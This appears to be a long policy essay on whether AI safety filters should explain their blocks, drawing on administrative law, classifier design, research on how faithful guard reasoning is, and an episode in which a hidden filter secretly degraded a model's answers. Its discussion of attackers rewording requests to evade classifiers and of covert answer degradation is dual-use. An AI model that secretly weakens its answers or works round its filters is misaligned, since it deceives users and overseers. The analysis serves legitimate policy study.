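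The duty on US lenders looks the most manageable for a filter, because lenders also use scores to refuse large numbers of people. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific "principal reasons" or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders usually pick the reasons from a standard list, with entries such as insufficient income for the amount requested, and don't have to reveal how much income would have been sufficient. If a lender relied on a credit score, federal law also entitles the applicant to see the score and the range of possible scores, but not the lender's cut-off.

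These reason codes describe the applicant's file, whereas "bio" only names a subject the filter covers. A lender can therefore tell someone how its rule applied without disclosing the rule. An AI company could do the same with a short list of codes for what triggered the refusal, such as "your question", "an attached file", "a web page the model read" or "an earlier message". If the guard could identify the trigger reliably, the code for an attached file would help the vaccine researcher more than the full text of the biology rule.

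| Duty | The rule itself | How it applied | How close the case was | What would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency denies a request | Not always | Yes, briefly | No | No |
| US agency withdraws a licence | Yes | Yes | No | Often |
| EU institution takes a decision | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hosting service restricts content (Article 17) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US lender refuses credit | No | Yes, the main factors | Partly, through the credit score | No |

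All of these duties require some account of how the rule applied, not just a citation. If "cite its rule" means only naming the rule, the proposal requires less of AI companies than the law requires of lenders. If the proposal also required a sentence on what in the request triggered the rule, it would require about as much.

Another American doctrine is not in the table because it concerns the reasons for having a rule at all. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) arose after a US agency scrapped its requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that the agency had ignored the difference between detachable automatic belts and ordinary manual ones, and had not explained why it didn't require belts that people could not detach. It had therefore not offered a "rational connection between facts and judgment".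 An agency that changes course must also acknowledge the change and address the interests of people who relied on the old policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better.

None of the six messages to the researcher would meet that standard. Anthropic would have to explain why a filter aimed at dangerous laboratory work has to catch questions about infant immunity, and why a narrower filter would not be enough. It could publish this explanation once for everyone, which would be much less work than explaining each block. This would also require the people who choose the rules to justify them, and they can still improve those rules.

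### What blocked users learn now

Software developers who use Claude get a structured record when a classifier guard blocks a request. Anthropic's server returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and an explanation in plain English. The response also includes one of five listed categories, which names the policy area that triggered the guard.

| Category | Requests it covers |
|---|---|
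| cyber | Could enable cyber harm, for example by helping to develop malware |
| bio | Could enable biological harm, for example through dangerous laboratory methods |
| frontier_llm | Could help develop competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning |
| general_harms | Fall under some other part of the usage policy |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any of these categories except the reasoning one. The ban on helping competitors comes from Anthropic's commercial terms, so the codes at least let a developer tell whether a block protects the public or the company's business. This is more useful than a bare notice, and any filter that enforces both kinds of rule should give its users the same information.

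The explanation adds very little to the category. Anthropic's example, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", only restates the definition of the cyber category. The TSA's second email had the same defect. If Anthropic were a federal agency, Judge Edwards would presumably want to know why the request could enable cyber harm. Anthropic also warns that the wording may change and that developers should show it to users but not write programs that depend on it. A developer can therefore count how many requests the guard blocked as "bio" but can't reliably track more specific grounds over time.

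Some blocks come with no reason. When a refusal doesn't fit a named category, both the category and the explanation are null (empty), which Anthropic describes as "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder". This is odd, because the general category already covers every other area of the usage policy, and it is hard to see from the outside what is left over. A null may be more honest than a wrong label, but any version of the proposal would require a company to name the rule behind such a block.

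If a developer has switched on Anthropic's automatic fallback, the category also appears next to the weaker model's answer, at the point where that model took over. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send messages in the conversation straight to the weaker model. Those answers include no category, because no guard has blocked anything new. The developer can still see which model answered, but a user who missed the first explanation won't see it again unless the developer's software repeats it.

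Anthropic's guidance is most helpful for the internal reasoning category. It lists common prompts that trigger the category, notes that the wording may be hidden in a tool description or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and suggests what to ask for instead, such as a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. If a reworded request still fails, the developer can contact support and quote the request's ID. The guidance comes close to telling developers what change would have passed, but it is general advice and doesn't address the particular request. For biology, Anthropic gives examples of sensitive areas but much less help with rewording, presumably because such advice could help people who intend harm.

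People who use the Claude app get a less precise account. They see a notice of the switch and can read Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. For Opus 5.5, it lists virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas where dual-use questions may trigger a switch, and everyday health questions as safe. According to the page, editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". Anthropic invites users to report a block that seems unrelated to any of its listed filters, but users can judge that much better if they know which filter blocked them. The vaccine researcher could read the page, wrongly guess that a virology question had caused the switch, and spend an afternoon rewording it.

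When Google opened its Gemini models to outside developers in December 2023, it gave them separate ratings for harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content. Each rating placed content in one of four bands, from negligible to high, by how likely it was to be harmful. A rating shows roughly how close a request came to the boundary, which Anthropic's categories do not. Google had a practical reason to provide ratings, since developers could adjust the filters' thresholds and needed to see the effect. That reason doesn't apply to a biology filter whose threshold the company alone controls.

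All of these codes come from separate filtering systems. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the user gets whatever reason the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself if that seems prudent, but it may not give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that the answer is its best.

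Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid citing bad intent unnecessarily and to basically never lie, so any reason Claude gives should be polite and true. This is fairly respectful, but it leaves correction to the model's discretion. One of the document's examples is close to the researcher's field. Claude should not give real help towards a biological weapon even to someone who probably wants the material for vaccine research, because the risk of assisting the rare malicious user is too high. Claude could explain such a refusal without accusing her of anything, by telling her that she is probably honest and that the rule exists because of the few people who aren't.

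OpenAI has put more of its effort into publishing rules in advance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI describes it as including "explicit, legible rules" and as a public reference point that people can use to criticise the company's approach. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version, it said the text was meant to cover every reason it intends its models to refuse. A user who reads the Spec can therefore learn the grounds for refusal before she asks anything, and can object to any that seem too broad. But a published rulebook doesn't tell her which rule was applied in a particular refusal. The Spec also covers only the behaviour of models, and a separate classifier guard may block more or less than the Spec would. If ChatGPT refused to answer the vaccine question, the researcher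 could look for the passage that seemed to fit best, but she would need OpenAI to tell her whether it was the one used.

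## Whether a filter's stated reason is accurate and useful

If OpenAI told the researcher which passage of its rulebook had stopped her question, she would assume that the passage had played a part in the decision. That is usually a fair assumption when a human official decides, but it can be false for a classifier guard, even if everyone at the company is honest, because the guard may have blocked her question without applying any rule. American courts have a doctrine about reasons given after a decision, which comes from a dispute over shares in a water company.

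### Reasons found afterwards

Between 1937 and 1940, the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, submitted several reorganisation plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Meanwhile, its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it refused to let them convert their shares as other holders could. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

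In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the SEC had based its order on a rule courts had never laid down, one barring managers from trading in their company's shares merely because they were managers. The SEC then offered the Court a better argument, that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order.

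A court can therefore uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds on which the agency made it. As Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, judges are more lenient with lower courts and Congress. They will affirm a lower court's correct result even if its reasoning was wrong, and they regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. But only the SEC had the authority to make this policy judgement, so the judges could not make it for the SEC. An agency's reasons need no particular form or polish, but they must be clear enough that a court doesn't have to guess at them.

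The managers gained little from winning. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. *Chenery* entitles people to a fresh decision, which may go against them again. The ruling is also consistent with the defeats of the pilot and the record company, because the agencies in those cases had recorded proper reasons at the time.

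*Chenery* doesn't bind Anthropic, but the same principle matters in practice to a blocked user, because she will appeal against whatever reason she is given. If the vaccine researcher is told that her question was about growing viruses, she will show that it wasn't. But if the real cause was her attachment, the block will stand, and staff who read her complaint may fix the wrong thing.

Lawyers have already applied the doctrine to government use of AI. Ping argues in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* that an AI system's explanations must be faithful to the process the system actually followed. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* compares an unfaithful explanation to pretext, where an official gives a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds. Courts tolerate some pretext because agencies can't do without officials, and because oaths, whistleblower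 protections and transparency laws encourage officials to be candid, but neither reason applies to a model.

### How a rule becomes a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's guards and gives example rules from a constitution about chemical weapons. Restricted topics include acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, while harmless topics include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

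A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes queries that span these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples to produce more, adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text, and trains the classifier on the result. As the main model writes, the classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, without looking up the constitution.

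OpenAI describes its own older classifiers in the same way. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. A classifier trained this way might become very good at detecting unsafe content and still be unable to identify which rule the content broke.

Her sense of what to stop could also differ from the code. If most of the marked suitcases with hidden compartments were also red, she might stop too many red ones. A biology classifier could similarly learn to react to the names of viruses when the rule concerns methods for growing them. The Fable 5 guard doesn't simply follow the text of its constitution, so to change what it blocks, Anthropic had to rewrite the constitution, produce new training data, retrain the classifier and test whether the new version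 behaved as intended.

The safety margin makes an accurate citation even harder. A request within the margin breaks no rule about dangerous biology, so a notice claiming that it did would be false. The filter blocks the request because it looks too much like ones that do break the rule.

Citing a rule is also harder for Anthropic's newer guard, which adds a probe's score to a classifier's. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the probe's signals to the model's "gut intuitions" and reports that the probe and the classifier pick up different things. A request can therefore cross the threshold even if neither score would be high enough alone and the two reflect concerns with no rule in common.

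### What three kinds of guard could truthfully report

Unlike Anthropic's, some guards return a category along with the verdict. Llama Guard, a family of freely downloadable guards from Meta, writes "safe" or "unsafe" and then a code for the type of harm. Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts unsafe content into nine fixed categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and politically sensitive topics (listed in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 2026).

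A company can truthfully pass on such a label, because the guard did assign it, but it can't assume that the guard applied the company's own policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested Llama Guard on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching harmful posts and penalises flagging harmless ones. Llama Guard got 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from got 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. It seems to have kept using the categories it learned in training, in which case a notice attributing its decisions to Bluesky's rules would have been wrong.

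OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a developer's written policy as input along with the content to be judged, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The developer can therefore change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, for content related to biology. Small, fast classifiers first pick out that content, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed taxonomy.

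| What the guard produces | What a notice could truthfully report | What it could not claim without further testing |
|---|---|---|
| A score only | Which guard fired, and that the score passed the threshold | That the request broke a particular rule |
| A verdict and a category | The category the guard assigned | That the guard applied the company's written policy |
| Reasoning and a verdict under a supplied policy | Which policy the guard read and which rule it cited | That the cited rule decided the outcome |

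If a guard produces only a score, the honest reason would be "Our classifier scored your message above the limit." Regulation B does not accept a similar reason from lenders.

A company could give a better explanation without changing the guard, by running it again on parts of the request. Suppose Anthropic removed the researcher's attachment and the score fell below the threshold. It could then tell her truthfully that she would have got her answer without the attachment. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that such an explanation takes little effort to produce and needs no insight into the model's workings. But they doubt that such explanations help people much in contesting a decision, because they are a poor tool for finding errors in the data or the computation.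 The researcher would know that her attachment had caused the block, but not whether the guard had misclassified a weakened vaccine strain as a dangerous one.

Guards that read a written policy can also mislabel text and give inaccurate reasons. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models. It warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given.

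### Whether the written reasoning drives the verdict

A guard model's verdict may be fixed before it writes any reasoning, even if it discusses a rule before blocking a request and so appears to satisfy *Chenery*. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this on small guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Na had such a guard redo its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

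The stable verdicts are weaker evidence than Na suggests, because real reasoning should also give the same answer each time, as it does when someone repeats a sum. The probe is better evidence because it suggests that the guard had reached its verdict before it began reasoning. Na's training comparison also supports this view. Two copies of one model, trained on the same 127,465 examples with and without the written reasoning, got F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100. If the verdicts depended heavily on the reasoning, removing it should have lowered the score. But these guards had only one to three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and their task was to recognise harm in general. Na expects reasoning to matter more where a policy has several steps or exceptions, and a good biology policy would have both.

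Majumdar and colleagues gave larger, general-purpose models Bluesky's moderation policy, divided into 177 rules, at different levels of detail. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This is fairly good evidence that written rules influence verdicts overall, because only the policy changed.

The rule a model cites may not be the one that influenced it. Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the policy when justifying their verdicts on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, each left about half the rules uncited. When they agreed on a verdict, they tended to cite the same rules (a rank correlation of 0.82), but when they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. If one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first more often cited the definition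 of rudeness and the second more often cited the exceptions. The same pattern could appear whether each model had followed the rules to its verdict or had chosen rules to support a verdict it had already reached.

The way developers train these guards makes them quite likely to argue for a verdict already chosen, as an advocate does. In *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a larger model that already knows the correct verdict writes the sample reasoning that the guard learns from. The team then discards samples in which the reasoning misapplies the policy or fails to support the verdict. This filtering helps, but the guard still learns from justifications of answers fixed in advance. After ordinary training, some guards also described a danger and then passed the content, while others explained why a request was acceptable and then blocked it, which would give a user who saw the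 explanation strong grounds for appeal.

A filter's stated reason can also be factually wrong. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the explanations given by guards that judge images with text. They split each explanation into small factual claims and compared these with the image. When a seven-billion-parameter model simply reasoned and then decided, the image supported between 73% and 81% of the claims, depending on the dataset. A model more than four times as large did no better. Some methods made verdicts more accurate but explanations less accurate, so a company can't assume that a guard with accurate verdicts also gives accurate reasons. Even when the guards described the image correctly, they were more prone to invent a harm than to overlook one. If text guards share this tendency, harmless users will receive most of the false reasons.

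These results suggest that a company should not quote a guard's reasoning to a user as the basis for a decision, at least until it has tested that reasoning. Na proposes a fast guard that gives no reasons, with a written rationale added afterwards if someone asks for an audit trail. That rationale seems harmless as a way to help staff sort through complaints, but giving it to the user as the reason for the decision would be like the SEC's argument before the Supreme Court, which was a plausible defence of an order made on other grounds.

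The second *Chenery* decision suggests a better use for the same technology. After a fast classifier flags a request, a policy-reading model could make a new decision, with the power to release the answer. The reasons given would then come from the model that made the final decision, even if they were imperfect. OpenAI's arrangement for biology already looks much like this. The extra computation should be manageable because the slower model reads only what the fast one flags.

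However, filters that give reasons may catch less harmful content. Na set two guards to flag 1% of harmless content. The guard that gave no reasons caught 44.8% of harmful content, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. For the most dangerous subjects, a company might sensibly keep the better detector and give a less detailed explanation.

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, points out that engineers who can't explain a particular output can still describe what data they trained a model on, what they built it to predict and how often it errs. The note concludes that such information may satisfy the letter of US administrative law while sometimes missing its aims. Anthropic could still tell the researcher what share of the biology requests it blocks turn out to be harmless. She would learn something about whether the filter is defensible, but nothing about her own case.

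### What reasons do for the people who receive them

The largest studies of explanations for blocked content come from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Jhaver and other colleagues separately surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair.

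Neither study was an experiment. Moderators choose which removals to explain, and they may put more effort into explaining them to users who seem likely to improve. The result for bots is still encouraging for AI companies, which could not write to each blocked user by hand. But a Reddit bot usually enforces a simple rule, such as a required title format, so its explanation is nearly always accurate.

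The experimental evidence on AI refusals concerns their wording and content more than their accuracy. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Responses that gave general information but withheld the actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Why the person wanted the information made almost no difference to the ratings. A decent answer from the fallback model may therefore matter more to the vaccine researcher than a well-worded reason. But the experiment measured how responses came across. It did not test whether an explanation helps someone spot a mistake and get it corrected, which is the main purpose of reasons in administrative law.

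A user's satisfaction doesn't show whether a reason is true. She sees the explanation and the block but not the connection between them, so she may well prefer a fluent false reason to an awkward true one. Ping warns that people tend to defer to automated systems, particularly when a plausible explanation comes with the decision. The best argument for giving no reason is that a researcher without one knows she is guessing, while a false reason may lead her to stop looking for the real cause or to accept a block she could have overturned.

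The objection is right about false accounts of a decision, but an accurate account of a mistaken decision can still be useful. The TSA's first email to the pilot was wrong about his flight school, but he could correct the mistake because the email accurately reported what the agency believed. The message "The guard treated your attachment as instructions for growing a dangerous virus" would be just as useful to the researcher if that was what happened, even if the guard had badly misread the file. If the guard had reacted to something else, the message would waste her time.

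A company can test whether its notices identify what triggered a block. It can take a sample of blocked requests, remove the trigger named in each notice, and count how often the filter then allows the request. If the filter nearly always does, the company has good grounds for naming that trigger to users. If many requests are still blocked, the company should give the category and say that it doesn't know what in the request set off the filter.

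## Whether stated reasons help attackers

An accurate notice would help the vaccine researcher get her answer, but it might also help someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus. Companies and governments often defend secret decision rules on this ground. For an AI filter, the case for withholding a piece of explanation rests on five premises:

1. Attackers do not already learn as much from the block itself.
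2. The explanation narrows their search for a way past the filter.
3. They can act on it cheaply.
4. The company cannot adapt its filter as fast as they adapt their requests.
5. The added harm exceeds the benefit to honest users.

Whether these premises are true can depend on the kind of explanation. Attackers learn a great deal from an exact score but almost nothing from the label "bio". In June 2026, Anthropic used this kind of argument to withhold even notice that a filter had acted.

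### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic disclosed that a filter would limit Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development", which means work on the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing the chips they run on. The cyber and biology filters openly passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but this filter would keep Fable 5 answering and make its answers worse without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (passage quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

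AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports protests from open-source developers, from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and from former employees. Late the next day, Anthropic agreed to make flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and to give developers a reason. At launch, Anthropic had listed reason codes only for cyber, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It added the code "frontier_llm" later.

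Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and explained its reasoning. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Making a filter robust takes time. An invisible filter could be aimed more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly and block very few harmless requests. Now that the filter was visible, users would see more false positives until the classifier improved.

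This explanation makes sense because a company needs a wide safety margin if attackers can see when a filter acts, but may need only a narrower one if they can't. Hiding a filter is therefore a partial substitute for a wide margin, which would block more honest users.

However, the honest users whom a hidden filter catches are much worse off. Suppose the visible filter has to act on ten times as many requests, a multiple Mowshowitz uses for illustration. In a million requests, the hidden filter would weaken 300 answers, and the visible one would send 3,000 requests to Opus 4.8. Assuming almost all of these users are honest, the hidden filter does less damage only if one secretly weakened answer does less harm than ten labelled answers from a slightly weaker model. That seems unlikely, because a user who doesn't know an answer is weak may build a product on it.

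The hidden filter also harms the users who sent the other 999,700 requests, because they can't be sure that theirs were not among the 300. Mowshowitz accepts that visible blocks show attackers what gets through, but argues that it is worse for large numbers of users to suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd.

The extra false positives may also have been temporary. By September 2026, three months after making the filter visible, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with low volumes of false positives. This is only moderate evidence, because Anthropic defines false positives narrowly.

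Critics also suspected that the secrecy served Anthropic's business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the filter, which is that Claude might speed up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It adds that the company is uncertain how severe this risk is. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two further reasons. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building competing AI systems, and the company did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

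Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the leading company should restrict itself first. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why AI research did not simply get a visible classifier, as biology had.

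Now that the filter is visible, researchers can collect blocked requests and see whether they concern dangerous work or merely competing products. With a hidden filter, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's account. The change didn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all, and Willison wanted the company to drop the category.

Secrecy could also have spoiled outside tests of the model, a concern Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect raised in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. How testers handled Fable 5's visible filters suggests he was right. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as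 a failure. The testers behind another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, searched the logs to separate tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over.

Neither method works if testers can't tell which answers a filter has weakened. The filter would probably have done most harm to tests of how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research, making the model look less capable than it was in an area where Anthropic saw a risk. The case for hiding a filter completely therefore fails on its last premise, even though attackers do learn something from a visible one.

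### What attackers learn beyond the block

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares two hidden defenses for a house. A pit covered with leaves may well catch the first trespasser, but his friends will then know where it is and can tell everyone else, so hiding it no longer helps. A hidden camera can record one trespasser after another without being noticed, so its secrecy can last for years.

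Swire (2004) argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that secrecy is a weak defence when attackers can easily make repeated attempts and learn from each one, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. The same applies to AI filters, because attackers can learn from which requests are blocked or allowed, even without a stated reason. The added risk of stating reasons therefore depends on how much more attackers can learn from a block with a reason than from one without.

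Attackers learn as little from a reason code as the vaccine researcher does. The code is more informative if the request covered several subjects, but even then it doesn't explain most of the text.

Citing a rule gives attackers new information only once, because the first person to receive it can post it online. Anthropic already publishes a rough version of its rules in its help pages. The full constitution behind a classifier would be more sensitive. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August 2026, it described the permitted uses in detail. It warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and they could use a detailed list of exceptions to choose their disguises. So it is less risky for Anthropic to publish what it forbids than to publish every exception.

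Even the full rules would only roughly indicate what the filter blocks, because the classifier doesn't check requests against them and its safety margin blocks some requests they allow. This makes a cited rule less useful to both the vaccine researcher and attackers. If companies move to guards that follow a written policy closely, each citation will tell both groups more.

Explaining how the rule applied can help attackers more, depending on how precise the explanation is. "An attached file triggered the filter" is often enough for an honest user. Quoting the exact sentence responsible would save her some time, but it would also show attackers what the filter detected and, by implication, what it missed.

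An exact score is even worse, because attackers can see whether each attempt comes closer to passing. The last message on the researcher's list, which states what change would have passed, can give attackers a way past the filter. It is safe only when the change removes the danger, such as when the company tells a user to leave out instructions for growing a virus.

### How easily attackers can use a reason

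Not everyone who learns a decision rule can exploit it. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming "over-blown". They ask how closely the features a system uses are tied to what it is meant to assess, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A lender that says it considers income gives most applicants little to exploit, because income is hard to raise and a higher income makes repayment more likely.

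AI filters do badly on the first two of these tests. A filter sees mostly text, which is easy to change, and the wording of a request is only loosely related to what the person intends to do. So the premise that attackers can easily act on a stated reason is true for nearly every request, however much the company explains.

The last test favours openness more. If a reason leads an attacker to drop the dangerous part of a request, and the model then answers the rest, the filter has made no mistake. An attacker who wants a biological weapon also needs much more than one answer. In its risk assessments, Anthropic looks at whether a model can guide someone through long tasks in which many stages can fail. If a stated reason saves the attacker a few attempts at one stage, they still have to get through all the others, and every further attempt gives the company another chance to notice. This is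 less reassuring for hacking, where a single good answer may be enough.

The strongest evidence for secrecy comes from research on software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But a software flaw gives attackers a way in, while a filter's rule only describes what the filter protects. The result is therefore strong evidence against telling users exactly what would have passed, but much weaker evidence against naming a category.

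### How quickly a company can respond

Swire's householder can make the trespassers' map outdated by filling in the old pits between attacks and digging new ones. An AI company can do something similar by retraining a classifier, but this is slow. Anthropic needed almost three weeks for its new cyber classifier in June, even with its newest model offline. Its rewritten biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, arrived two months after launch. Attackers can reword a request in minutes, so the argument for secrecy is right about speed.

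The risk of telling attackers why a request was blocked depends on how much damage they can do before the company responds. If someone gets past the cyber filter and finds a bug in a program, Anthropic can fix the filter and the program's developers can fix the bug, but nobody can recall a biological virus after its release. Detailed reasons are therefore easier to defend for most cyber requests, where the company can survive a few successful attacks and learn from them, than for the most dangerous biology requests.

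Disclosure can also help the defender. Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side. Open-source software is the classic case for openness, because outsiders who can read the code can find and fix flaws. A military base is the classic case for secrecy, because its commanders can improve the defences themselves and brief their soldiers without telling anyone else.

An AI filter has something in common with both. As at the base, only the company can change the defences, and users who know the rule can report mistakes but not fix them. Their reports will mostly concern harmless requests that were blocked, which helps make the filter more precise rather than harder to break. But unlike a commander, the company usually can't tell legitimate users from attackers, so any explanation it gives the vaccine researcher is also available to attackers.

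Verified access removes part of this difficulty, because Anthropic can explain a block more fully to the staff of a laboratory it has checked. For example, it could tell them which passage of a protocol triggered the guard, while telling an anonymous user only that a file had triggered it.

### When secrecy makes a filter less accurate

Even if a company cared only about accuracy, secrecy could be a mistake. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that decides on loans while applicants try to improve their scores in ways that don't affect whether they will repay. It defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when it keeps its rule secret minus its error rate when it publishes the rule, so a positive price means the bank makes fewer errors by publishing.

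Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants with a true score of 60 or more will repay and the rest won't. Each applicant is willing to make the effort to raise the score the bank sees by as much as 20 points. The bank expects this and sets its cut-off at 80. Of 100 applicants, 25 have true scores below 40, 25 have 40 to 59, 30 have 60 to 79, and 20 have 80 or more.

If the bank publishes the cut-off, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach 80 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no errors. If it keeps the cut-off secret, applicants have to guess it from other people's results. If they guess 78, only two points too low, those with true scores of 60 to 77 raise their scores to 78 and stop, and those with 78 or 79 do nothing. The bank then refuses all 30 applicants with true scores of 60 to 79, although every one of them would have repaid. The price of opacity is 30 percentage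 points.

Now suppose the bank sets its cut-off at 60 without allowing for gaming. If it publishes the cut-off, the 25 applicants with scores of 40 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and get loans they won't repay. If it keeps the cut-off secret and everyone guesses 58, those 25 fall short and the bank makes no errors. The price of opacity is minus 25 points, which means secrecy helps here.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must increase the bank's error rate if it changes the result for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under a published rule. Secrecy can correct at most the errors that the published rule would have made, so beyond that point it must create more errors than it corrects. In the example with a cut-off of 80, secrecy changes the result for 30% of applicants and the published rule makes no errors, so the condition holds.

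They also used 20,222 real loan records to simulate applicants gaming a lending rule. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule were refused. Applicants with few contacts did worst. If AI filters work the same way, secrecy will hurt a researcher working alone more than a group of attackers who share what they find.

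The loan model also suggests that secrecy is wasteful when an AI company's filter has a wide safety margin. Such a filter resembles the bank that set its cut-off at 80, because its designers have already allowed for people who try to get round it. The wide margin blocks some requests from honest users, who can't easily adjust them without being given reasons. A filter with a narrow margin resembles the bank with a cut-off of 60, for which secrecy was useful. Anthropic's decision in June fits this pattern, since the hidden filter was the one with the narrow margin.

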